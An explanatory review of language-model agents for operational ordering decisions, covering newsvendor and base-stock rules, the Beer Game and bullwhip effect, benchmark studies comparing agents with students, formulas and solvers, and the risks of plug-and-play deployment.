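# Language-model agents in operational decision-making: reliability, evaluation and the risks of plug-and-play deployment

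## Ordering decisions, the standard formulas and language-model agents

Operational decisions are the recurring decisions needed to run a business or service, such as how much stock to order, which job to run next, what to charge and how many people to put on a shift. Companies are beginning to hand some of them to agents built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Here, an agent is a language model that repeatedly receives the state of a system from a program, which then carries out the model's output as an action. Most research so far concerns ordering stock.

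A shop that sells a single product must decide how much to order before it closes today. It has 6 units on the shelf and another 9 on the way from a supplier that takes four days to deliver, a delay called the lead time. Today's order will therefore serve customers who come in four days from now or later, and the shop doesn't know how many there will be. If it orders too much, the surplus ties up money and shelf space, which is a holding cost on every unit for every day it goes unsold. If it orders too little, it runs out. In some trades customers then wait and the seller owes them the goods (a backlog), but in an ordinary shop they go elsewhere and the sale is lost. The shop must decide again tomorrow, with slightly different numbers.

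Shopkeepers have long made ordering decisions from experience. Operations research (OR), the discipline that turns such problems into mathematics, offers rules for making them by calculation. Researchers usually test an agent against one of these rules, which serves as the analytical baseline.

### The newsvendor problem

The simplest ordering decision covers a single period. A newspaper seller buys papers in the morning before knowing the day's demand, cannot buy more at noon and cannot sell leftover papers the next day. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, point out that many businesses face the same problem, such as a clothing retailer that must commit to a collection months ahead or a manufacturer choosing capacity for a computer that will soon be obsolete.

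The solution comes from thinking about one more unit. Call the selling price p, the unit cost c, and the salvage value of a leftover s. If the extra unit sells, the seller gains p − c. If it doesn't, the seller loses c − s. The more units there are already, the less likely the extra one is to sell, so at some quantity q the expected gain has shrunk until it just equals the expected loss:

(probability that demand exceeds q) × (p − c) = (probability that it does not) × (c − s)

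Rearranging gives the rule. Order the quantity at which

probability of meeting all demand = (p − c) / (p − s)

The ratio on the right, called the critical fractile, is the cost of a lost sale divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a leftover unit. A retailer should therefore order more of a high-margin product than of a low-margin one, even if demand for both is the same.

In Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment, the product sold for 12 francs, leftovers were worthless, and demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. At a unit cost of 3 francs, the fractile is 9/12, or 0.75, so the best order is three-quarters of the way up the range, at 225. At a unit cost of 9 francs, the fractile is 0.25 and the best order is 75. Average demand is about 150 in both cases, and ordering the average feels safe but reduces expected profit. At the lower unit cost, an order of 150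 has an expected profit of 903 francs a round, compared with 1,017 for an order of 225. At the higher unit cost, it has an expected profit of 3 francs, compared with 114 for an order of 75.

The 34 business students who played thirty rounds of this ordering game still ordered too close to average demand. They ordered too little of the high-profit product and too much of the low-profit one, although the software would show them the profit distribution for any quantity they asked about. Risk aversion cannot explain this pattern, because a risk-averse buyer would order too little of both. Schweitzer and Cachon found two explanations that fit. People may start from average demand and adjust too little, or they may dislike finding out afterwards how far their order was from actual demand. A replication project, whose results UT Dallas publishes under the paper's title, reproduced the pattern in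 full, and researchers have since tested language models for it.

It is harder to say how much such errors cost a real firm, but one figure comes from a fashion manufacturer. According to Schweitzer and Cachon, Fisher and Raman (1996) applied newsvendor logic there and raised profits by about 60% over what the firm's managers achieved unaided.

### The base-stock policy

Most goods keep overnight, so a shop that reorders every day needs a rule that accounts for the stock it already has. The usual rule is the base-stock policy, also called order-up-to. The shop sets a target for its inventory position, which is the stock on hand plus the supply line (goods ordered but not yet received) minus any backlog. Each day it orders enough to bring its inventory position up to the target.

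The shop from the opening example has 6 units on hand and 9 on order, so its position is 15 and it orders 5 to reach its target of 20. A buyer who counts only the units on the shelf orders 14. If 4 units sell the next day and nothing arrives, the position of the buyer who counts both falls from 20 to 16, and that buyer orders 4. The buyer who counts only the shelf sees 2 units and orders 18, although 23 are already on order.

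*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tests agents in a simulated supply chain where customers buy an average of 4 units a day and an order takes four days to arrive. Expected demand over the lead time is therefore 16 units. The other 4 units in the target of 20 are safety stock, held in case demand is higher than expected. The size of the safety stock depends on the same trade-off as the newsvendor's order. A unit of backlog costs 1.0 a day and a unit in stock costs 0.5, so the fractile is two-thirds, and it is cheapest to accept a shortage about one time in three.

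That calculation, taken alone, gives a cushion of 2 units. Joo and colleagues searched for the cheapest target by simulation and arrived at 4, because the supplier in their chain sometimes runs out and delivers late. The textbook rule assumes that the lead time is known and that future demand will have the same average and spread as past demand. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives both assumptions as reasons why such rules can perform poorly in practice. A target computed from summer swimwear sales, for example, is wrong by October. An order lost in transit stays in the inventory position as though it were still coming, so the shop under-orders every day until somebody notices.

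OR has remedies for many of these cases, such as statistical tests for a shift in demand or formulas that follow a trend. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this but say it is difficult to fit every possibility into one general method. They also note that the optimum is notoriously hard to find, even for a single product, when there are lead times and unmet demand is lost. Their baseline, a capped base-stock policy that limits the size of each order, is a good approximation but not optimal. An agent that beats an analytical baseline may therefore still be far from the optimum.

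### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

The shop's supplier has a supplier too, and a chain of sensible buyers can perform very badly. Management teachers have demonstrated this since the 1960s with the Beer Distribution Game, developed at MIT. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player receives a shipment, fills the incoming order as far as stock allows, and decides how much to order from the next firm up the chain (the factory decides how much to brew). Orders take time to travel up the chain and beer takes time to travel down, so every player except the factory waits at least four weeks for the beer they order. Each case costs $0.50 a week in stock and $1.00 a week in backlog. The team tries to minimize its total cost, but the players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

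In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed eleven such games with 44 players, including MIT students and senior executives of a computer company. Each simulated firm began with 12 cases in stock and a steady flow of 4 a week. The only outside change came in week 5, when customer demand rose to 8 cases a week and stayed there. Yet factory orders climbed to an average peak of 32 cases a week, about fifteen weeks after the change. Backlogs then turned into excess stock, and orders collapsed. On average, teams' costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

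To find out why, Sterman fitted a formula to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line), and never less than zero

Here α is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to correct in one week, and β is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account. The best value of β is 1, which the base-stock policy uses. The players' average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 took more than two-thirds of their supply line into account.

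Sterman compares the mistake to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter walks past. One factory player did almost exactly that, with a β of zero and an α of 0.65. This player ordered about two-thirds of the same shortfall three weeks in a row, reached 50 cases a week, and later held 69 unwanted cases. A factory player on another team received more erratic orders from the distributor but counted the whole supply line, and placed orders that varied less than the distributor's. Few players thought they had caused any of this, and when asked afterwards to sketch customer demand, most drew a large wave.

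Sterman suggested that in real industries the problem more likely arises because each firm knows its own orders and plans but not its competitors', so no firm sees the total on order. He did not find it credible that purchasing managers forget their own open orders.

The bullwhip effect is the growth of order swings from the retailer back towards the factory, and companies have seen it outside the classroom. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, the name came from Procter & Gamble, whose executives were examining orders for Pampers. Babies use nappies at a steady rate and retail sales varied only modestly, but distributors' orders varied much more, and P&G's orders to suppliers such as 3M varied more still. Hewlett-Packard found the same pattern with a printer.

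Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, traced the effect to four causes, none of which requires anyone to be careless:

- Demand signal processing: each firm treats a larger incoming order as news of higher demand, raises its forecast and adds safety stock on top. With long lead times that can mean weeks of extra stock.
- Order batching: firms save up small orders to spare paperwork and freight, so the supplier sees nothing for a while and then a lump.
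- The rationing game: when goods are short and the supplier shares them out, buyers ask for more than they need.
- Price variations: buyers stock up during a promotion and then go quiet.

So a firm can have the bullwhip effect even when its staff are perfectly rational. In a 2006 experiment summarised by Joo and colleagues, Croson and Donohue tested whether the effect also occurs without any of these causes. They gave every player the demand distribution, held prices constant and removed the need for batching or rationing. The swings persisted, partly because players again undercounted the supply line. Better data and steadier prices would therefore not correct the orders of a person or a language-model agent that leaves out goods in transit.

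### How an agent places an order

In the experiment by Joo and colleagues, a separate agent runs each of four companies. Each day, a program writes a text giving the company's role, its lead times and costs, the range of customer demand, today's stock, backlog and supply line, and one line for every past day. The program sends this text to the model and asks for a reply in JSON, a format that software can read, with a whole number to order and one short sentence of explanation. It extracts the number and places the order. The simulation then moves forward a day, as goods arrive, customers buy and costs accrue. The model retains nothing between calls, so the daily record has to serve as the agent's memory. Over forty days, the four agents make 160 decisions.

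In Joo and colleagues' sample text for day 16, the importer has 12 units in stock, no backlog and 12 units on order. A base-stock rule with a target of 20 would order nothing, since the inventory position is already 24. The text also includes three notices: a typhoon is approaching, the chance that the port will suspend operations has risen from 50% to 70%, and the port will in fact close tomorrow, with reopening expected around day 20. The plain rule uses none of this information. For their baseline, Joo and colleagues extended the rule to raise the importer's target by the probability of closure times the 12 units that a three-day closure would hold up. The main attraction of using a language model here is that the agent takes in the notices as written, without such an addition.

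The same text shows how an agent could repeat the mistake Sterman's players made. It lists stock and supply line as separate numbers, so the model has to add them itself and may count only part of the supply line.

Extracting the order from a model's reply can also cause problems. In 11 of the 6,640 replies from one model, the text contained two different orders, the later one 1 to 3 units lower, and the program took the first. In a live system, someone has to decide in advance which order to use and what to do when a reply contains no usable number.

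Unlike a formula, a language model may also order different quantities when given the same inputs. The model writes its reply one token (a word, part of a word or a number) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "5" has a probability of 60% and "6" has a probability of 30%, some runs will order 5 and others 6 from the same inputs.

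Most providers let the user set a temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the commercial interfaces still return different answers to the same question at this setting. Part of the reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digit of the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

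Rounding alone would give the same error every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on the same laboratory's work, explains why the error varies. A provider usually processes a customer's request in a batch with other customers' requests, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the machine adds numbers, and therefore the rounding error. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit is enough to swap their ranking, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. Fixing the seed of the random-number generator does not prevent this. The solution is serving software whose results do not depend on the batch, which a shop that rents a model over the internet cannot control.

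Even a one-unit difference in today's order changes tomorrow's stock, and therefore the text the agent works from tomorrow. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) named the growth of such differences between repeated runs the agent bullwhip. Joo and colleagues stored every reply and reused it whenever exactly the same text came up again, so that two scenarios could not diverge by chance before the first warning.

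### Plug-and-play deployment

Before a firm can use a base-stock policy, it has to estimate demand, measure lead times and estimate the cost of a lost sale. A language-model agent will produce an order quantity from a description in ordinary language, without any of this work. Plug-and-play deployment means connecting a general-purpose model to live decisions without training it for the task or testing it on the firm's own data. Long and colleagues expect most firms to use the strongest models through standard interfaces, with little ability to retrain them, and ask whether such models can manage a supply chain "as is".

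A firm remains in this category even if it gives the model careful instructions and caps spending. These precautions may help a good deal, but the firm still has no measurements of how the model behaves with its products, suppliers and costs. A firm that first tests the agent on two years of its own sales records does not belong in the category, even if it never alters the model.

Researchers disagree about how much of an ordering decision the model should make. Long and colleagues come closest to the view that a capable model can make an entire routine ordering decision if it is suitably instructed and constrained, or trained further. Others would keep the model out of the calculation entirely. In Duan, Hu and Jiang's system, the model gets figures such as the holding cost from a conversation with the manager, and an optimisation program works out the policy. Baek and colleagues argue that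 a formula should propose an order, the model should adjust it based on what it has read, and a person should make the final decision.

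## The case for letting a capable model decide

An ordering formula needs someone to choose a demand model, estimate its parameters for every product and notice when they have gone out of date. A shop with forty suppliers and no analyst has nobody to do this. A general language model needs only a description of the shop, not custom mathematics.

The model can also use information written in words, such as an email from the wholesaler saying its driver is ill until Thursday, or a council announcement of a street festival on Saturday. Nobody can add a term to a formula for every such event. Even Baek and colleagues, who favour keeping a formula in the process, found that agents did well when orders went missing in transit.

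Language models are also improving. A firm that rents one can upgrade each year by changing a setting, whereas a base-stock rule will be no better in five years than it is now.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put this case to managers in its strongest form in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*. They write that world-class supply chain management is becoming "a plug-and-play capability" with minimal development costs. They believe autonomous systems can replace both human managers and automated systems that follow human-designed rules. But they say the day for this has arrived "at least in the lab", and they advise firms to start with constrained pilots.

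Software companies make a similar case with bigger numbers. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) say that agents can detect and respond to a disruption in minutes, where companies once took days. Metzger runs industry AI at SAP, a large business software company. They cite a Gartner forecast that spending on supply chain software with agents will grow from under $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion by 2030, and a McKinsey estimate that agents could cut the cost of goods sold by 4–7%. Both figures are projections, and the article gives no measured savings from any company. Gieger and Metzger recommend clean data, connected systems and industry-specific AI (which SAP sells) rather than plugging in a general model, and they warn that a poorly governed system can make wrong decisions faster and at larger scale.

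### Agents against student teams

The measured results come from simulations. The best known is the Beer Game study by Long and colleagues, in which four agents running the same model play the four roles. The researchers compared the agents' results with those of 12 student cohorts at Georgia Tech, more than 100 people in all, who had played the same game.

Over 20 weeks the student teams' costs averaged 3,207. GPT-5 mini, with no tuning, averaged 2,142, which is 33% less. Qwen-3 4B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, averaged 728, or 77% less. The best set-up gave Qwen's agents the current customer demand and capped their budgets, and it brought the average down to 652, a cut of 80%. (The appendix credits the two Qwen results to Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older model. This is probably a slip, because Qwen-3 4B also cost about three-quarters less than the students in a 25-week version.)

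The student average excludes one team, whose cost was 208,920. The other eleven teams' costs ranged from 695.5 to 8,784.5, and four very high ones pulled the average far above the median of 1,735. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 23% higher than that median, and seven of the eleven teams did better. This comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because its average includes its bad runs, but "33% better than humans" does not mean better than most of the teams. Qwen's result is more robust, since only one student team beat the untuned version and none beat the best set-up.

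### Model choice, information and instructions

Long and colleagues also varied the model, the information it received and the wording of its goal. These are the average costs over 20 weeks, before considering how widely identical runs differed:

| Model | Untuned | Customer demand shared | Goal reworded | Best set-up tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 3,956 | 2,171 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 2,620 | 1,596 |
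| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,758 | 1,063 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 678 | 1,236 | 652 |

The choice of model mattered most. Moving from GPT-4o mini to its successor GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and moving from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 cut them by 82%. The researchers credit reasoning, in which newer models work through a problem in steps before they answer. But reasoning alone was not enough, since DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

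To test shared information, the researchers added an orchestrator, an extra agent that sees the whole chain and passes on selected facts but places no orders. As the theory of the bullwhip effect would predict, every model's costs fell when the orchestrator passed on the current week's customer demand. The reductions ranged from 7% to 38%.

Next the orchestrator added five weeks of demand history and an analysis of demand volatility. GPT-4o mini improved again, to 69% below its untuned cost, but the stronger models did worse than with the single demand figure. Long and colleagues think the extra material distracted them. The stronger models may instead have misapplied the standard advice to hold more safety stock when demand is volatile. Customer demand in this game changes only once, so the current figure is all a model needs after the change, and a history that spans the change makes steady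 demand look volatile. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Data on inventory position and goods in the pipeline also helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. This is surprising because a base-stock rule uses the same data.

In the last change, the researchers replaced the goal "minimize total costs" in the instructions with "minimize the weighted average of backlog and holding costs", which cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% and GPT-4.1 mini's by 33%. They call the effect on stronger models negligible, but in their own appendix the new wording raised GPT-5 mini's costs by 22% and Qwen's by 70%, and lowered Llama 4's by 15%. Qwen's increase was far larger than its combined savings from shared demand and a budget cap.

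Tuning may not carry over to a new model either. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of organising an agent that plays the retailer in the Beer Game. Having several copies of the model discuss the order gave the lowest cost of the nine with DeepSeek-V3 but the highest with GPT-4.1. A firm that upgrades its model each year may therefore have to tune and test again each time, which makes relying on upgrades for easy improvement less appealing.

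### Beating students and beating a formula

The people in the human comparison were students, not supply chain professionals. Long and colleagues defend the comparison by citing earlier research that found the two groups perform about equally well in the Beer Game. This defence seems sound as far as it goes, and the senior executives among Sterman's players in the 1980s also did badly.

But professionals playing the game cannot use their planning software or phone the supplier, as they could at work. They play as badly as students, which shows how people order without those tools, but a firm needs to know whether an agent beats the system it already has or could cheaply install. The study's cost tables include student teams and language models but no ordering formula, so the study offers no comparison to support the claim that agents can replace automated, rule-based systems.

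A rough calculation suggests that the missing comparison with a simple rule matters. The simple ordering rule in Sterman's study cut human players' costs by 90%, while the best agents cut them by 80%. The two games differed in length and players, so we can't tell from these figures which is better, but a formula can clearly achieve an 80% cut.

In their article for managers, Long and colleagues explain that the newer models did well because they frequently applied the order-up-to policy, while older ones often gave no coherent reason for their orders. If the winning strategy was a textbook rule, a few lines of code could carry it out at almost no cost and give the same answer every time. The model's contribution would be choosing the rule, which is useful to a firm with no analyst.

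### Two studies that include a formula

*InvAgent* (Quan and Liu, 2024) put GPT-4 in charge of all four companies in a simulated supply chain for 12 rounds. The agents had no training for the task and saw no worked examples. Each saw its stock, backlog, recent sales, incoming deliveries, the expected customer demand and the latest order from the next firm downstream, and gave a short reason before its order. GPT-4 did better than a base-stock rule in four of five demand patterns.

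The base-stock rule was a poor one, however, because Quan and Liu set each company's target equal to its production capacity, which was at least 20 units whatever the demand. In one pattern customers bought 2 units a round on average and deliveries took two rounds, so the retailer's target was several times what it needed. In the appendix they try other simple rules, and at least one beats GPT-4 in four of the five patterns. Picking the best rule after seeing the results gives the rules an advantage, but lowering the base-stock target by a fifth was enough to beat GPT-4 in three patterns.

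With constant demand of 4 units a round, Quan and Liu also told the agents to choose only 0, 4 or 8 to improve their results, but the chain's cost was still 156. One of the rules in the appendix orders up to the last round's sales multiplied by the lead time plus one, plus any backlog. This rule's cost was 120, which later work showed to be the lowest possible.

That later work is *AI Agent Systems for Supply Chains* (2026), which Yoshizato, Shimizu and colleagues presented at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the InvAgent prompt with two added texts. The first describes the order of events in each round and when a delivery becomes available. The second explains the base-stock policy in English, as a procedure the agents must "follow strictly". The target is expected demand × (lead time + 1), with safety stock if needed.

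With both texts and constant demand, the four agents reached the optimum exactly. The original prompt had left costs 47% above it.

The procedure was responsible for most of that last step to the optimum, since Quan and Liu's rule does nearly the same arithmetic without a language model and reaches the same 120. More impressively, o4-mini came within about 3% of the optimum with the first text alone, which explains only how the game runs, so it must have worked out most of a good policy itself. GPT-5, a newer model, did worse with the same text, missing the optimum by 23% at medium reasoning effort and by 77% at high.

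The success was also limited to what Yoshizato and colleagues call a restricted scenario, where demand is constant and every agent knows it in advance. They tested four more scenarios in which demand rose or fell in steps, again announced beforehand. With the full procedure, o4-mini's results fell short of the optimal value by 115% to 425% of that value. In one scenario with rising demand, adding the procedure increased the gap from 138% to 425%. Yoshizato and colleagues explain that safety-stock calculations rely on past demand and cannot follow a trend. An experienced planner who knew next month's demand would have ignored the formula, but the agents apparently did not.

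Some evidence favors the view that better models will need less help. With the original InvAgent prompt and medium reasoning effort, GPT-5's average gap over the five scenarios was 94%, compared with 123% for o4-mini. Yoshizato and colleagues take this as a sign that future models will make sophisticated decisions without elaborate prompts. So far, though, policies they trained by trial and error for each scenario have done much better, with average gaps of 34% and 43%.

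### What newer models have changed

The main models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so a defender of the view can fairly ask for results from current ones. Joo and colleagues compare current models with a well-tuned base-stock rule and with a rule that imitates human players, using Sterman's estimates. In normal weather, with no typhoon warning and the port open, a supply chain run by GPT-6.1 Terra cost 4% more than one run by the base-stock rule. GPT-6.2 Sol cost 16% more, Claude Opus 5.5 44% more, Claude Sonnet 5.5 77% more, and the rule that imitates human players 116% more.

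All four models beat the imitation humans, Terra by 52%, but did worse than the formula. Joo and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort and tuned the formula on the exact demand distribution, which no real firm knows. A shop without an analyst might reasonably accept a 4% penalty, but it could not have known beforehand that the penalty would be 4% with Terra and 77% with Sonnet.

Other recent tests have had mixed results. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), which simulates a supply chain with disruptions, newer models scored below scripted policies in five of six cases. However, GPT-6.1 Sol has beaten a simple rule in a simulation of months of operation.

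Joo and colleagues tested the claim about reading directly by running each chain with and without the typhoon warnings, with the port closing half the time in both versions. The agents clearly registered the warnings. In the days after the first one, every order from the two Claude models came with a reason that mentioned the storm or the port. Yet on average the warnings raised costs in all four chains, by 17 for Terra, 26 for Sol, 62 for Opus and 169 for Sonnet, although the increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. Even when the port closed, the warnings did not lower any model's average costs. Terra's chain ordered about as much extra stock as the expected shortage justified, and the other three ordered roughly two to three times that amount. In those three, even the retailer and wholesaler stocked up, although neither buys through the port. When Joo and colleagues made the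 base-stock chain do the same, its lower tiers drained the importer's stock before the closure.

They would have done little to improve the formula either. In the best response Joo and colleagues found, only the importer added half the expected shortage to its target, which lowered the chain's expected cost by about 1% compared with ignoring the typhoon.

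## The case for leaving the calculation to a solver

Most of the agents in the typhoon test understood the warnings but still ordered too much. A firm could use a language model only to work out what a manager or a notice means and express it as mathematics, and then use a tested algorithm to choose the quantity.

The algorithm runs in a solver, a program that takes a goal and a set of limits and searches for the best plan within them. Given the same inputs, it normally returns the same order. When an order looks wrong, the owner can look up the lead time and costs behind it, which tell them more than an agent's one-sentence explanation. For many standard problems, the solver's plan is also provably the best possible. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) say in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey of the field, that this guarantee holds only if the formulation, the mathematical statement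 of the problem, is correct.

### From a conversation to an order

In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026) built such a system for small businesses without an analyst. It starts with a table of twelve rows, all marked "undefined". The rows cover the planning period, the type and distribution of demand, whether goods spoil, whether unserved customers wait or leave, the costs of holding stock, running out and placing an order, the lead time, the limits on storage and order size, and the manager's tolerance for risk.

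A language model, GPT-5 mini, interviews the manager. After each answer it fills in the table rows it can, compares the answer with earlier ones, and asks about a gap or contradiction. In one test conversation, the owner of a bike repair shop first described unmet demand as lost sales and later asked for a mixture of lost sales and backlog. The agent pointed out the conflict and asked the owner to choose between the two. It took about nine rounds to complete the table.

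A separate program then works out two policies. One is an (s, S) rule: when the inventory position falls to s or below, order enough to bring it up to S. This adapts the base-stock policy to a fixed cost per order, because the shop can skip days when it would order only a few units. The program simulates many pairs of s and S and keeps the best. The other policy is a neural network that learns by trial and error on simulated demand. The program recommends whichever policy has the lower value of

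expected cost + e^(−λ) × standard deviation of cost

λ runs from −10 to 10 and expresses the manager's tolerance for risk. At 10 the choice of policy depends almost entirely on the average cost, and at −10 it depends almost entirely on the spread. Finally, another language-model agent explains the policy. If the network scores best, the agent can also offer the simpler rule and state how much more it would cost, which was 20.5% in one example.

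The network lacks some of the benefits of a solver. Nobody can tell from its weights why it placed a particular order, and there is no proof that its orders are the best possible. A manager who wants to check the reasoning has to use the (s, S) rule, even when that rule costs more.

### The simulated manager and the 32.1% saving

Interviewing real managers is slow and expensive, so Duan and colleagues built a simulated one. They had 66 people play store managers in an online chat, collected 1,184 of their replies (such as "maybe 3 days max" when asked how long items stay fresh), and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer in the same way. For each test, GPT-4o invented a business with a full set of true figures, and the simulated manager described it in conversation. The researchers then simulated the resulting policy under the true figures, even if the system had misunderstood them.

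Across 70 invented businesses, the system's costs averaged 32.1% less than GPT-4o's, and they were lower in 68 of the 70. GPT-4o interviewed the same simulated manager but chose a policy by itself. The savings averaged 26.8% with a one-day lead time and 33.8% with a seven-day lead time. Duan and colleagues report that the savings grow with lead time, but the difference could be chance, because those averages come from 15 and 11 businesses and results varied widely.

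GPT-4o's answer for the bike shop included the 80-unit storage limit, but its rule was to order back up to 80 whenever total inventory fell to 89 or below. A program could follow this rule by ordering after every sale, though Duan and colleagues call it physically impossible. Under this rule, the shop would pay the fixed cost of an order nearly every day.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o the true figures directly, and its costs did not fall. They conclude that it struggles with calculating, not with understanding the manager. In an October 2025 draft of the same paper, complete figures had cut GPT-4's costs by 10.8%, but that result came from a single business.

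The comparison is badly dated. GPT-4o was released in 2024, is not a reasoning model, and had no solver to use. Newer models did much better in the Beer Game, and the best one in the typhoon study came close to matching a tuned formula. The 32.1% is therefore a poor guide to what a firm would save today. Kumar, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems*, found that the best models of early 2025 could already match standard solvers on a range of simulated decisions, once someone had stated the problem for them.

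Part of the argument still holds as models improve. Duan and colleagues point out that a language model needs long and costly reasoning to approximate what a standard algorithm computes in milliseconds, and that the number it produces may still vary. A current model can also write and run a search program, but then a program does the calculation, which is what they recommend.

The test also favored the solver. GPT-4o invented each business from the same list of figures that the table requires, so nothing outside the table could affect costs. The simulated manager always had the right figure to draw on, even if it answered vaguely, whereas a real shopkeeper may not know what a lost sale costs.

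### When the model supplies the demand

A new product has no sales history from which to fill in the demand row. Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SAA*, let a language model supply the missing distribution. SAA stands for sample average approximation, a standard OR method. It takes a list of possible demands, works out how each order quantity would do against every one of them, and picks the quantity with the best average. The list normally comes from past sales, but here it comes from the model. (*AI Agents for Inventory Control* tests a close relative, in which the model supplies forecasts to a base-stock rule.)

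For the newsvendor problem, the researchers used 30 weeks of sales of 300 trouser products from the retailer H&M. They gave each of four models a product's description and the sales figures of 100 other products, and had it estimate the mean and standard deviation of the product's weekly demand. The baseline pooled the sales of all 300 products and treated them alike. Averaged over many possible values of the critical fractile, the models' estimates led to orders about as good as the baseline's. The models did substantially better than the baseline when each method was judged at the fractile where it did worst.

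The models did better than random guesses at choosing which sushi to offer and what to charge for cocoa. But rankings from just 15 real sushi customers matched or beat most of the model-generated ones. Much of the gain in pricing came from the models' tendency to give amounts ending in 0 or 5, as people do when asked what they would pay. Baek, Chen and colleagues warn against trusting model-generated distributions too much, since the optimiser uses an invented distribution exactly as it would a measured one.

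### A correct answer to the wrong problem

Suppose a shop sells 10 tubs of yoghurt a day. It pays $40 for each delivery and 2 cents a day to store a tub. If it orders every T days, it holds 5T tubs on average, so its daily cost in dollars is

40/T + 0.1 × T

This is lowest at T = 20. The solver therefore orders 200 tubs every 20 days, at a cost of $4 a day.

But the formulation leaves out the yoghurt's 10-day shelf life. Under the solver's plan, half of every delivery spoils, and the shop then has nothing to sell for 10 days. With the shelf life included, the best plan is 100 tubs every 10 days, at $5 a day. The harmful plan looks cheaper than the correct one in the solver's figures because removing a limit can lower the minimum cost a solver finds but never raise it.

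Now suppose the formulation includes the shelf life but gets a unit wrong. The manager says "we sell about 70", meaning 70 a week, and the table records 70 a day. The solver orders about 530 tubs every seven or eight days. This plan would respect the shelf life if the shop sold 70 tubs a day, but it sells only about 75 before the next 530 arrive. The completed sample table in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* gives units for the holding cost and the lead time but not for demand.

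People make these mistakes too. The 2025 draft described a higher λ as a stronger preference for low average cost, but its formula multiplied the spread by e^λ, which has the opposite effect. The 2026 version adds the missing minus sign, but a solver would have minimised either formula.

### How often language models get the formulation right

The shelf-life error is what *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls a silent failure. The program runs and returns a plan that satisfies every limit in the code, but the code describes the wrong problem. To measure how often language models formulate problems correctly, researchers usually give a model a word problem, run the program it writes, and compare the final cost or profit with an answer key.

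The answer keys are unreliable. For *OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a team of OR faculty and PhD students reviewed three widely used tests and found that between 41% and 51% of the problems needed correction or clarification. Using the same method, one model scored 40–60% on the original versions and 70–90% on the corrected ones. The table combines the best published scores that Peran and colleagues collected with the corrected-test scores of OptiMind, a fairly small model trained for this work.

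| Test | Problems | Best score, original answers | OptiMind, corrected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 289 short textbook-style problems | 97.3% | not tested |
| Mamo-Complex | 211 undergraduate-level problems | 85.8% | 92.3% |
| IndustryOR | 100 problems from industry | 57% | 78.5% |
| RetailOpt-190 | 190 retail inventory problems | 31.1% | not tested |

GPT-5 scored 4.7 points higher than OptiMind on the corrected IndustryOR, and slightly lower on Mamo-Complex.

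The lowest score is on RetailOpt-190, the test closest to a shop's own problem. Lian and colleagues wrote its problems around limits that affect one another. A short shelf life, for example, forces more frequent orders, which may conflict with the lead time. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a feasible plan for 91.1% of the problems but a correct formulation for only 0.5%, or one in 190. Claude Opus formulated 22.6% correctly, which rose to 31.1% with the researchers' prompts and checks.

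Word problems also supply figures that a firm would have to extract from its records. *NLData2Opt* (2026) tested models on deriving the figures from data, and the best score was 0.77 out of 1. None of these results include the models in the typhoon study, which are newer and would probably do better.

A fixed table like the one in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* avoids most of this risk because a person wrote the formulation and the language model only fills in numbers. However, the system cannot represent a limit that has no row in the table.

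### What checks can catch

The simplest check is to run the program and let the model use the result to revise it. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that this raised average accuracy for all 11 models tested. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the plan held more stock than the warehouse could hold, and the model used this output to correct a reversed inequality.

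Lian and colleagues test a formulation by changing one figure drastically and solving again. If the yoghurt's shelf life drops from 10 days to almost nothing and the cost stays at $4 a day, they conclude that the formulation leaves out shelf life. But a limit may have no effect on the plan even when the formulation is correct. Li and Hai (2026) rebuilt this check in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, and it wrongly flagged 54.9% of correct formulations.

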